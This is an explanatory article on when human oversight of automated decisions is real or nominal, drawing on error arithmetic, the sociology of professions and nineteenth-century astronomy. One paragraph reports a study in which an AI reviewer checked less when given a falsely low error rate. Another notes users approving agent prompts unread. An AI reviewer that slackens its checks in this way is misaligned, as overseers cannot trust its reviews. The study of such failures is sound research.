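# Where human judgment survives in AI oversight after successive automation

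## What makes human oversight real rather than nominal?

Human oversight is the practice of having people supervise an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and software companies all rely on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. An *oversight role* is a post whose holder may inspect, change or stop what an automated system produces. Such roles often appear when an organisation automates a task and keeps some of the people who used to do it to check the results. Later the organisation may automate the checking too, and have those people check the automated checker. This is *successive automation*, in which each wave of automation takes over the checking that the last one left to people. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether the person at the end of the chain still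 changes anything.

Two reviewers can approve the same share of a machine's decisions and have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose a machine grants or refuses 10,000 benefit claims a year and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who approves 99% of its decisions *overrides* the other 100, which means replacing the machine's output with another. A careful reviewer might fix 95 errors and reverse 5 correct decisions, leaving claimants with 90 fewer wrong decisions. An idle reviewer who reverses every hundredth decision unread, to look busy, would on average fix 1 error and reverse 99 correct decisions, leaving claimants with 98 more wrong decisions.

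Two measures from medical testing distinguish a careful reviewer from an idle one. *Sensitivity* is the share of true problems that a reviewer flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound cases that the reviewer passes. The careful reviewer has 95% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity. The idle reviewer, who reads nothing, has only 1% sensitivity but still has 99% specificity.

The approval rate settles the matter only at the extreme. An operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, puts it. That operator supplies a *nominal sign-off*, an approval that would leave outcomes the same if someone removed it. (The idle reviewer above is worse than nominal.)

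### What a reviewer needs

To correct an error, a person needs evidence beyond the machine's answer, the skill to interpret it, time to do so, and authority to change the outcome. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for one of the risks they see in deployed AI, and warn that a review step can formally remain in place after reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to use it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require an overseer to have causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention), and "fitting intentions", meaning a real wish to reduce the risk. The last condition is easy to overlook, since a reviewer can meet the other three and still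 be working to meet a quota.

Access to evidence beyond the machine's answer probably matters most in making oversight real. A reviewer who sees only that answer has nothing to check it against and is prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, which experiments with radiologists have measured. Staff on a child-abuse hotline are better placed because they have the caller's account as well as the computer's risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that such staff were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

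Bail judges vary in how well they override algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of that group chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, suggests that judges who do so may be better at identifying what is relevant in information the algorithm lacks, though the evidence for this comes from only 62 judges.

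A reviewer only needs to recognise a bad output to stop it, but must be able to do the task to replace it. That skill tends to fade once a machine does the work.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the clearest case of an overseer having too little time to act, the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for about the next four seconds, and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver had been looking down for six seconds, but a warning that late could not have helped even an attentive person.

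Overseers can lose their authority in practice without anyone formally withdrawing it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers could change the category. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) reports that the advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call choices like these "pseudo-options" because the person only seems able to influence the system. The same paper describes a failure of intention in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff could in theory have stopped wrong notices, but managers set volume targets and many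 employees passed the notices on without proper review.

### Net correction

Suppose now that a reviewer does have some ability. Whether the review helps is then a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the machine's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The *net correction* per case is

p·h − (1 − p)·f

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding means flipping the answer, so h is the reviewer's sensitivity and f is one minus the specificity. With more than two possible answers, h can be lower than sensitivity, because a reviewer may spot an error but replace it with another wrong answer.

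The table shows the results per 10,000 cases for a hypothetical reviewer who fixes half of the machine's errors and introduces errors into 1% of its correct outputs.

| Machine's error rate (p) | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Net correction | h/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 90 | +410 | 9 |
| 2% | 100 | 98 | +2 | 49 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 99.5 | −74.5 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 99.9 | −94.9 | 999 |

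At a 2% error rate the reviewer's whole contribution is 2 cases in 10,000. At 0.5% the same person, working exactly as well as before, does net harm of about 75 in 10,000. The last column comes from setting the formula to zero, so that p·h = (1 − p)·f, and rearranging:

h/f = (1 − p)/p

The reviewer in the table has a ratio of 50 and breaks even when the machine errs in about 1.96% of cases. Each improvement in the machine raises the ratio a reviewer needs to break even. Since successive automation keeps lowering p, a reviewer can go from useful to harmful without working any differently. h is likely to drop as well, because an automated checker removes the errors that are easiest to spot and leaves the harder ones to the reviewer.

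A reviewer who overrides only when nearly certain can do better. Such a reviewer might fix only 20% of the errors but spoil just one correct output in a thousand. The ratio of h to f is then 200, which is enough to break even at an error rate of 0.5%. If a reviewer's overrides are unrelated to whether the machine is right, h equals f and the formula reduces to f·(2p − 1), which is negative for any machine that is right more than half the time. The bail judges whose overrides were no better than random are in roughly this position.

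Planners often leave f out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which presents a model for deciding which cases to send to people, explicitly makes the simplifying assumption that reviewers are always right. With h = 1 and f = 0, the net correction is p, and more review always means fewer errors. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from a survey of experiments that people discount accurate advice and rely on inaccurate advice.

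Some errors also do more harm than others. Let m be the harm from a machine error that stands and s the harm from a correct output that the reviewer spoils. The gain becomes p·h·m − (1 − p)·f·s, and the break-even ratio is multiplied by s/m, which can reverse the result. At p = 0.5%, where the reviewer introduced more errors than they caught, suppose that a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, as a missed tumour might be compared with a needless second scan. The reviewer now prevents 250 units of harm per 10,000 cases and causes 99.5, so the review is well worth having. At p = 2%, if a false alarm is twice as harmful as a missed error, the small gain becomes a loss of 96 units. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop* that a reviewer who tries to catch more errors will usually raise more false alarms too.

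Reviewers cost money as well. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to send a machine-read figure to a person, given the loss from an error, the cost of a review and the chance that an error remains afterwards. In the terms used above, and assuming every wrong outcome causes the same loss, net correction must exceed the review cost divided by that loss. For the reviewer at p = 2%, whose net correction is 0.0002, an error must cost more than 5,000 times as much as a review. If a review takes one minute, the loss must be worth more than 83 hours of the reviewer's time.

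The reviewer's beliefs affect h, though none of the above accounts for this. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer of AI-written drafts. The instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near that break-even rate. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3% but it was actually 30%, the model made about seven fewer lookups. People are unlikely to calculate so precisely, but anyone who believes a system is nearly always right has less reason to check it, and a long record of good results encourages that belief.

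Almost any reviewer helps when a machine is very bad. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud without human involvement, and Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its findings wrong. Among alleged frauds that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. These are different cases, so the gap does not give a value for h, but the reviewers very likely prevented some errors. Even so, 44% is a poor result. The EDPS, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until it is fixed. A large net correction may therefore be a sign of a poor machine.

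### Approving, monitoring and setting aims

The European Commission's page on its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches to oversight. In the strictest form of human-in-the-loop oversight, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human in command sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its overall results, but does not decide individual cases.

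Requiring a person to approve every decision becomes a weaker control over time. Companies that build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, already report that users come to approve prompts without reading them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Reviewing results across many cases can instead lower the machine's error rate. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where for example a designer watches for declining performance over many cases and retrains the model. In the formula, the approver works through h and the designer lowers p. Cutting the machine's error rate from 2% to 1% removes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with the 2 removed by the reviewer in the table. Systemic oversight can also become an empty routine.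 *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which favours setting agendas and inspecting on a schedule, concedes that both can turn into "oversight theatre".

Chiodo and colleagues give the most exact account of how much a person's position lets them affect the result. They use the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that follows fixed rules but can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. The person is the outside source. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of final outputs possible, and the power to halt everything does not count. This gives three main set-ups.

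In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks the person no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. In *endpoint action*, it asks one question at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In *involved interaction*, it asks several questions, possibly without limit, and continues computing after each answer. For example, a route planner under trivial monitoring shows the driver one route to accept or reject. Under endpoint action, it shows several routes to choose from. Under involved interaction, the driver helps decide from the start where and when to travel, how many stops to make and what kind of road to use.

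A driver who can only accept or reject a route contributes one bit of information, and rejecting it does not produce a better one. Even h is doubtful for such a reviewer, because stopping an error does not correct it. Choosing from a list is better, but the program has already discarded every route that is not on it, and the driver cannot see why. A long enough list could in theory make up for this, but it would be too long to use. A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions, which anyone can answer in a few minutes, is equivalent to choosing from a list of 1,048,576 routes, one for each combination of answers.

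The formalism measures how much a person's answers can affect the result, and a badly informed person with more influence may do more damage. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction but acknowledge that it tires people when prolonged, that many small questions may change the result little, and that it becomes harder to tell afterwards whose decision caused a failure.

### Reasons other than correction

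Net correction measures whether the human makes outcomes more accurate, but that is often only part of the reason for having a human there, or no part of it. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a regulator may want a person to fill: correcting errors, acting as a backstop when the system breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects, bearing responsibility, showing that somebody has done something about the risk, slowing the process down, keeping a job in existence, and connecting the system with its users. Someone who adds nothing to accuracy may fill several of these roles well, and a regulator may reasonably accept a few more errors in exchange.

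Appeal and accountability fail under the same conditions as correction does. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) focuses on whether the person subject to a decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. An appeal to an official who cannot change the outcome gives them no such room. Accountability has a similar problem. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. An organisation can still put such a person's name on the decision, and the law may well hold them liable, but they then take blame that belongs to whoever designed or bought the system.

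Whether human oversight protects dignity is the hardest to judge. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong view that it is degrading for a machine alone to decide something important about a person, so human involvement is a form of respect regardless of its effect on accuracy. They find a weaker view more palatable, in which the human shows respect by hearing the individual's circumstances, giving reasons, and allowing a challenge. A nominal sign-off may satisfy the strong view, but it does not satisfy the weaker one. Oversight meant only to preserve a job is the easiest to achieve, since the worker only has to be present. It may harm other people, however, as in Crootof and colleagues' example of doctors who stay in the loop and injure more patients as a result.

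## Who decides which judgments stay with people after automation?

Employers rarely decide alone which judgments a machine takes over. The occupation that used to do the work, rival occupations, lawmakers, courts and insurers also influence the decision. The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave an influential account of such contests in *The System of Professions* (1988). He argued that professions compete for *jurisdiction*, meaning a recognised claim to a kind of work. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, quote his definition of it as "the link between a profession and its work". Because one profession's claim limits those of its neighbours, Abbott studied professions together, as a system.

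In this theory, professional work has three parts: diagnosis, inference and treatment (*Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*). A doctor classes a set of symptoms as a disease, reasons about what would suit this particular patient, and prescribes. A machine may take over only one of these parts. Professions also give work away, especially work that has become mechanical. According to *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026), Abbott called such work "dangerously routine" and thought that professionals should pass it to assistants to keep their own work expert. Librarians reduced cataloguing to rules and then passed it to the clerical grades of their profession. Work that has been reduced to rules is also easy to automate.

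Professions claim jurisdiction over work in law, before the public and in the workplace. *Working Under the Gun* points out that surgeons' jurisdiction is strong because laws, public opinion and hospital procedure all reserve to doctors the right to operate on people. In other fields, the three can differ. In the 1930s and 1940s, the American Bar Association signed national agreements with accountants, trust companies, estate agents and others about who could do which legal work. Abbott gave these agreements little attention in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) because they "had little to do with workplace reality". Similarly, a rule that a person must decide may not match what that person does all day.

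### What each settlement leaves to a person

Few professions win control of a whole field. Most disputes end in one of five limited settlements, in which two groups share the work on unequal or restricted terms. Abbott wrote about groups of people, but the right-hand column of the table extends his scheme to automation, because a machine's seller or buyer can claim work on its behalf.

| Settlement | Terms between two professions | Role left to a person beside a machine |
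|---|---|---|
| Full control | One profession does and governs the whole task | Decides every case, with the machine as an instrument at most |
| Subordination | One profession directs the other's work | Corrects and approves the machine's drafts |
| Division of labour | Each does a part, as equals | Does one part, and meets the machine's errors only where they affect it |
| Intellectual control | One controls the knowledge and lets the other practise | Writes the rules and tests the machine, but sees few cases |
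| Advisory control | One may interpret or partly modify what the other does | Explains or softens the machine's decisions, but cannot replace them |
| Division by client | Each serves different clients | Handles the cases that the machine does not, and sees none of the others |

These roles differ greatly in what they can correct. When work is divided by client, no one reviews the machine's share. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, report that almost 48 million Americans prepared their tax returns with online systems instead of a traditional adviser. The remaining advisers, however good, fix none of the errors in those returns. Intellectual control can still improve results by lowering the machine's error rate, but it doesn't catch individual errors.

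Professions can divide control of the same task in different ways. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications on nurse prescribing, which was then legal in seven countries, and found several arrangements. Some nurses assess the patient, diagnose and prescribe independently, which gives them full control alongside doctors, an arrangement that Abbott considered very rare. Others prescribe after a doctor has made the diagnosis, which is a division of labour. Others may only supply named medicines to patients who fit a written protocol, so the team that wrote the protocol holds intellectual control. Countries that introduced nurse prescribing to improve efficiency seemed to give nurses wider powers, although a review of published accounts cannot establish that one caused the other.

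Subordination is the arrangement most like ordinary human oversight. The machine takes a junior position, like that of the women who measured photographic plates for Harvard's astronomers. In a recent example, Baeza and colleagues interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres about software that outlines the healthy organs near a tumour so that planners can keep radiation away from them. Outlining by hand took half an hour to two hours per patient, by one scientist's estimate, and the software took five or ten minutes. An oncologist thought that about 75% of the software's outlines needed no change, roughly 25% needed a small correction and perhaps 2% had to be redone from scratch. When patients lay face down, the software confused left with right and once put the top of the thigh bone outside the body.

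Oncologists still approve every outline, as they did when radiographers rather than software drew the first draft. Baeza and colleagues call this a "partial discard" because the profession gives up the tedious drafting but keeps authority over the result. Staff welcomed the software partly because its blunders gave them a reason to stay in charge. That reason will weaken if the software improves, but the sign-off may well remain. Reviewers probably do correct errors at present, since an expert can check an outline against the scan beneath it. But the evidence is what staff said about their work, and nobody in the study counted the errors they missed.

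### One scanner, two hospitals

Abbott's theory explains past settlements better than it predicts new ones. A review written some thirty years after the book, also titled *The system of professions*, concludes that the theory can show where a contest will break out but not who will win, because it does not weight its many variables. *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix* (Schönfelder and Nilsen, 2016) objects that his concept of jurisdiction has no parameters that a researcher could test across health systems. Outcomes in a particular workplace therefore need separate study.

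Stephen Barley published the best-known study of this kind in 1986. He watched two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, begin using computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. He shadowed the doctors who interpret the images (radiologists) and the staff who run the equipment (technologists). He started before the scanners arrived and continued for nearly nine months after they came into use. He sorted conversations into recurring "scripts" and recorded who made each operating decision. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the study in detail and builds a mathematical model from it.

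Suburban started with one radiologist and two technologists who knew CT, plus two technologists who did not. The radiologist explained his preferences, the technologists showed that they were competent, and within three weeks they were solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the unit. The technologists had to discreetly teach their superiors, and some radiologists asked them what a scan showed. The radiologists grew anxious, blamed technologists for faults in the equipment, and eventually withdrew to their office. The technologists then made most routine scanning decisions themselves.

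At Urban, the doctors were the ones who understood CT scanning. The hospital recruited a radiologist with CT experience, paired him with one of its own who had kept up with the research, and transferred eight technologists from other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without explaining them, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The orders seemed arbitrary to the technologists, so they kept asking for more, and the doctors concluded that the technologists were not trying to learn. After four weeks, the doctors began staying out of the scanning area to encourage independence. The technologists followed them to their office with questions, which the doctors answered with derision. Two weeks later, the doctors were back at the machine.

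Urban later transferred out the four technologists whom the doctors thought least able and then, like Suburban, brought in radiologists new to CT. This time, these radiologists asked for help and got it. Technologists gained some discretion, but radiologists stayed in the room and kept more of their authority than those at Suburban.

Black and colleagues attribute the difference to relative expertise. In their model, a hospital gains from a new scanner fastest when doctors and technologists have similar skill in operating it. Doctors who know much less than the technologists avoid the machine, and doctors who know much more leave the technologists no chance to learn. The model fits the two hospitals it came from, which is weaker support than a correct prediction about a third hospital would be. Barley's graphs also show who made the decisions rather than whether they were right.

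Even so, the comparison is evidence against the view that technology or law alone determines who judges. Both hospitals were in the same state and had similar equipment, and radiologists formally outranked technologists at both. The Suburban radiologists gave up decisions that nobody had taken from them. They still made the diagnoses, but they had given up some control over their evidence, because how a technologist produces a scan affects what a radiologist can see in it. A supervisor who understands an AI system less well than the engineers do could give up decisions in the same way, out of embarrassment as much as overwork.

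### Licences, payment and liability

Workplaces can move judgment from one person to another quickly. The law usually changes more slowly, and it can preserve a job after the judgment has moved elsewhere. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) catalogues the American rules that do this. Some reserve an activity for licence holders, and about a fifth of jobs require formal certification. Others set staffing levels, reserve the final decision for a person, require a person at the controls, or hold a named person responsible for the outcome. Freight trains in the United States must carry two crew members. Rhode Island grocers must keep one staffed checkout open for every three self-checkouts. In the past year, seven states have passed laws requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.

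None of these rules depends on how many errors the person corrects. A federal court upheld North Carolina's restriction on drone operators whose maps and models counted as unlicensed surveying. Under such a rule, an unlicensed operator's map is unlawful even if it is accurate. Payment can work the same way. American insurers paid extra each time a clinic used computer-aided mammography, whether or not the computer had helped the radiologist.

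Liability ties a role to a person even more tightly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that many professional statutes place duties on a registered human, and a firm can deliver the service only through that person. It adds that where the law requires a professional to do what is reasonably practicable, a cheap tool that outperforms people can become compulsory. The professional then answers for the output of a system they are legally required to use. European law also gives clients a reason to want a professional's name on the work. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers AI systems as products, but it does not reach negligent professional services or compensate purely financial loss, as Bauer notes in *The Institutional Window* (2026). A company that loses money on bad advice must therefore rely on national contract and tort law, where a claim is easier to bring if there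 is an adviser to sue.

A role can persist for reasons unrelated to correction. Train crews are perhaps the clearest example. Some European countries run freight trains with one person while American law requires two, and the work hardly differs enough to explain this. The second person may still be useful, but testing that would require comparing accident rates under each rule, adjusted for differences in track and signalling, because the rule itself shows only what lawmakers decided. Inactivity is also a poor guide to whether a role is useful. A pilot may do very little on an ordinary flight and still prevent a crash once in a career, and the harm avoided could justify the post many times over.

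A legal duty can also make people more likely to actually check AI output. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) applies the American Bar Association's model conduct rules to AI-written legal work and concludes that a lawyer must independently verify every citation, quotation and holding. Partners are responsible for the work of their subordinates and assistants. A lawyer who could be disciplined over an invented case has a strong motive to look it up, and the training to recognise what is wrong with it. However, a firm that sets its fees on the assumption that AI has made the work quick may still leave its lawyers too little time to check.

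### Expertise without professions

Professions say their control protects the public, and they are partly right. At the cancer centres, senior staff insisted that juniors learn to outline organs by hand before using the software, because otherwise nobody would be able to recognise a bad outline. An employer interested only in this year's costs might have cut that training. Keeping routine work can also give a profession influence it would lose by delegating. *Producing Professional Authority through Scut Work* compared two groups who oversee laboratory safety. The radiation specialists kept menial tasks and gained authority over the researchers, while the biosafety officers delegated them and struggled to get researchers to comply. This finding contradicts Abbott's advice to pass routine work down. If it holds more widely, handing every routine inspection to a machine could leave inspectors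 with less power to get problems fixed.

But protecting professionals' work can harm clients. Rhode and Ricca (2014), in *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, recall a legal aid office in 1970s New Haven that had so many routine divorces that it took new cases on only one day a month. Private lawyers charged the equivalent of $2,000 to $3,000 for an uncontested divorce, which involved three forms and a hearing. Most poor people went without a lawyer. Comparing a lawyer's error rate with a machine's would leave these people out, because their alternative was no help.

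Richard and Daniel Susskind build a general argument on cases like this. Professions exist, they say, because nobody can know everything. Society therefore struck a "grand bargain" that gave doctors, lawyers and others exclusive rights to provide certain services, and in return they became the gatekeepers of their fields' expertise. The Susskinds think this bargain is failing, since most people cannot afford first-rate professionals and much of the work is opaque or old-fashioned. When firms break professional work into smaller tasks, many prove routine enough for other workers or machines. In the long run, the Susskinds expect machines and people quite unlike today's professionals to do most professional work.

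The Susskinds use the term "AI Fallacy" for the belief that a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks. This is their answer to professionals, who usually object that machines lack judgment. They made the same mistake in the 1980s, when they built legal software by having a specialist explain his reasoning and assumed that tasks experts could not explain were safe from automation. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by examining up to 330 million moves a second, without reproducing his intuition. For oversight, this means that a reviewer's role is justified by decisions that improve on the machine's, not by a special way of thinking.

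Critics doubt both the Susskinds' forecast and their account of what professionals do. *Automating the Professions*, a hostile review of their book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, accuses them of picking the gloomiest parts of a study that gave many professions a low chance of computerisation. It also notes that the number of paralegals grew while software took over searching documents for lawsuits. Its doubts about what software could do in law and medicine have aged badly. But it also argues that the Susskinds confuse a profession with the delivery of expertise, an objection that does not depend on how capable machines are. In its view, professionals also govern themselves to some degree, work for clients or patients rather than for shareholders, and settle conflicts between values, such as prolonging a patient's life against the quality of the time left. Following the sociologist Eliot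 Freidson, it treats this independence as a check on markets and managers.

One of the review's examples is whether it is too much to ask a health insurance policyholder to travel 25 miles, or 50, to see a specialist. A machine could apply either limit without a mistake, but nobody can count its errors until somebody has chosen the limit. That is a strong reason to keep people in charge of a system's aims, but a much weaker reason to have a licensed professional approve each case afterwards. It also does not show that the people choosing should be doctors or lawyers rather than patients or an elected legislature.

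## What judgment was left to astronomers when photography replaced the eye?

Looking through a telescope was the core of the astronomer's jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense, until photographic plates began to take over in the second half of the nineteenth century. A visual observer timed stars as they crossed a wire in the eyepiece, drew planets and nebulae (hazy patches of light among the stars), and estimated a star's brightness by comparing it with its neighbours. The only record was what the observer wrote or drew. A colleague who doubted it could check it only by observing the object again, and the object might have changed by then.

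Timing was the first of these skills to be doubted. In 1796 the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant who recorded star crossings about eight tenths of a second later than Maskelyne did. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel later found that experienced observers also differed from one another, and astronomers came to call the difference the *personal equation*. Rogers, in *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations*, defines the absolute personal equation as an observer's habitual interval between a star's actual crossing and the recorded one, and the relative personal equation as the difference between two observers' intervals. According to Museums Victoria, the usual gap was no more than a quarter to a third of a second. But surveyors worked out longitude from star timings, and an error of a third of a second misplaces a point on the equator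 by about 150 metres. In 1883 the Australian observatories therefore had a young scientist, Pietro Baracchi, visit them all and compare his timings with those of each colony's main observers.

Astronomers can subtract a constant timing error, but Rogers called the personal equation, the error particular to each observer, one of the most uncertain elements in such work. Canales (2002), in *Photogenic Venus*, describes two French responses. Charles Wolf of the Paris Observatory built an artificial star with a known crossing time and used it to measure observers' delays and train them to be steadier. Hervé Faye wanted to remove the observer altogether, replacing "his eye and brain" with a light-sensitive plate connected to a telegraph. A third solution was the transit micrometer, with which the observer keeps a movable line on the star instead of pressing a key as the star crosses a fixed one.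 *A Test of a transit micrometer* credits the device with removing nearly all of the personal equation, so for timing, giving the observer an easier task worked about as well as anyone had hoped photography would.

### The transits of Venus

Transits of Venus across the face of the Sun come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs. Observers far apart on Earth see Venus take slightly different paths across the Sun. Astronomers can use the difference to calculate the solar parallax, the angle that the Earth's radius would cover if seen from the Sun, and from it the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Dick (2004), in *The American transit of Venus expeditions of 1874 and 1882*, notes that each hundredth of an arcsecond in the parallax changed the calculated distance by about 100,000 miles. In the 1760s, observers tried to time the moment when Venus touched the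 Sun's edge, but a dark thread, the "black drop", seemed to join the two just then, and people standing side by side with the same instruments recorded different times.

Several countries turned to photography for the 1874 transit of Venus. In the American design, a clock-driven mirror sent sunlight through a lens to a plate 38.5 feet away in a darkroom. The Sun's image on the plate was four inches wide, and one arcsecond spanned about 1/450 of an inch. Photographers coated the plate with light-sensitive chemicals, exposed it and developed it on the spot. After the expedition, a measurer put the plate under a microscope, moved a fine wire to the edges of the Sun and Venus, and read off their positions.

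The Americans knew beforehand that what a plate showed would depend on the strength of the sunlight and on how fully the plate was developed. Newcomb gives this as their reason for not photographing the moment of contact in *Observations of the Transit of Venus, December 8-9, 1874*, the official report of 1880. A picture taken thirty seconds after contact under a low Sun might look the same as one taken elsewhere at the moment of contact. They therefore relied on plates of Venus well inside the Sun's disc. Newcomb writes that one reason they did not measure Venus's position at the telescope instead was the personal error people make in setting a wire against the edge of the Sun. The people measuring the plates would later have to make the same kind of setting under a microscope.

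The same error came back. British measurers found that an edge that looked sharp to the naked eye became indistinct under the microscope and disappeared when they placed the wire on it. In their official report, the British declined to treat the photographic results as comparable with the visual ones. Wolf had advised that one person should measure all the French plates, but there were almost 800, so four people shared the work, each with a separate machine. The physicists Armand Fizeau and Alfred Cornu eventually gave up and announced that the personal equation had reappeared in the measurements. The plates themselves caused some of the trouble, since the size of the image varied with the exposure, the light and the aperture of the telescope.

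With photography, observers no longer had to react to an event that lasted seconds, and people could repeat a measurement as often as they liked. But the images had blurred edges and discs of varying size, and the cameras differed so much that countries could not compare their plates. A second measurer could catch a colleague's slip but could not detect a fault introduced during the exposure, and nobody could retake the picture until 1882.

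Astronomers met in Paris in 1881 to plan their observations of the 1882 transit of Venus. Wilhelm Foerster, director of the Berlin Observatory, calculated that the probable error of the photographs was five times that of direct measurements. He had seen plates on which Venus looked like a pentagon, and he wanted no photography. The French planned to use it at only two stations. The British were mostly against it too, partly because they could hardly ask their government for more money after the 1874 transit. The Americans had about 200 measurable plates from 1874, the best results of any country, and took 1,380 more in 1882.

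Even the two leading Americans disagreed about how much to trust the plates. William Harkness, who measured them, believed in the method to the end and published a parallax of 8.809 arcseconds, after adjusting it to fit other astronomical constants. Simon Newcomb, who had urged photography on the commission, lost faith in it. When he combined all the methods in the 1890s, he gave the photographs a weight of 2, against 3 for the old visual timings of contact and 40 for one observatory's measurements of how the Earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of stars. Radar measurements have since put the parallax at 8.794. The visual timings in Newcomb's list average exactly that, partly by luck, since their probable error was 0.018. The entry that covers the photographs is 8.857, which amounts to an error of roughly 600,000 miles in the Sun's distance. People working with entirely different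 methods revealed this error, which more careful measurement of the plates would not have done.

Astronomers can at least re-examine plates. *Written on Venus's transit of 1874*, a guide by IMCCE, the Paris institute for celestial mechanics, lists an 1887 analysis that applied a new numerical method to the French plates and obtained 8.80, although with an uncertainty of 0.06.

### Nebulae

Photography did far better with nebulae, which stay still and give off little light. A plate can collect light for hours, but the eye can do so for only a fraction of a second. Before photography, drawings of the Orion nebula differed so much that astronomers argued over whether the nebula had changed. Henry Draper photographed it in New York in 1880, and by 1883 Andrew Ainslie Common's pictures from England included stars too faint to see through his telescope. In 1885, on a plate taken in Paris, the brothers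 Paul and Prosper Henry found a nebula in the Pleiades that generations of observers had missed. Isaac Roberts's 1888 photograph of the Andromeda nebula showed curved bands where a well-known drawing had two nearly straight dark lanes.

These plates removed the errors caused by tired eyes and unskilled hands, but the apparent size and shape of a nebula now depended on the exposure. An exposure long enough to record the faint outer parts turned the bright centre into a featureless blot, and a shorter one lost the outer parts. An astronomer who compared two plates without allowing for their exposures could conclude that the nebula had grown. Flaws in the coating could also look like faint stars or wisps of cloud. But anyone with a suitable telescope could check by taking another plate, which made these errors much easier to catch than those of 1874.

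A second plate helped less in deciding what the object was. Roberts's photograph of the Andromeda nebula was sound, but he took the nebula for a solar system in the making, and more photographs like it would not have corrected him. Astronomers measured the nebula's distance in the 1920s and established that it is a galaxy.

### Mars

The long exposures that suited nebulae worked poorly for Mars, which looks tiny and is blurred from one moment to the next by moving air. According to UNLV's *Percival Lowell photo*, a visual observer could wait for a moment of still air and then draw from memory, while the plates of the time were too slow to catch one. Percival Lowell, who founded an observatory in Arizona, drew Mars covered with straight lines, which he believed were canals built by intelligent Martians. A 1903 experiment had already given good reason to suspect the eye. According to Sky at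 Night Magazine's *What did astronomers believe about Mars before the Space Age?*, Walter Maunder and J. E. Evans showed people discs with random markings, under conditions like those of observing Mars, and the viewers saw canals.

Carl Lampland, one of Lowell's assistants, photographed Mars in 1905. Lowell announced in *First photographs of the canals of Mars* that the canals had now written "their own record", so that scientists in general could judge them as well as astronomers.

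 He thought this corroboration unnecessary for those who had seen the canals themselves.

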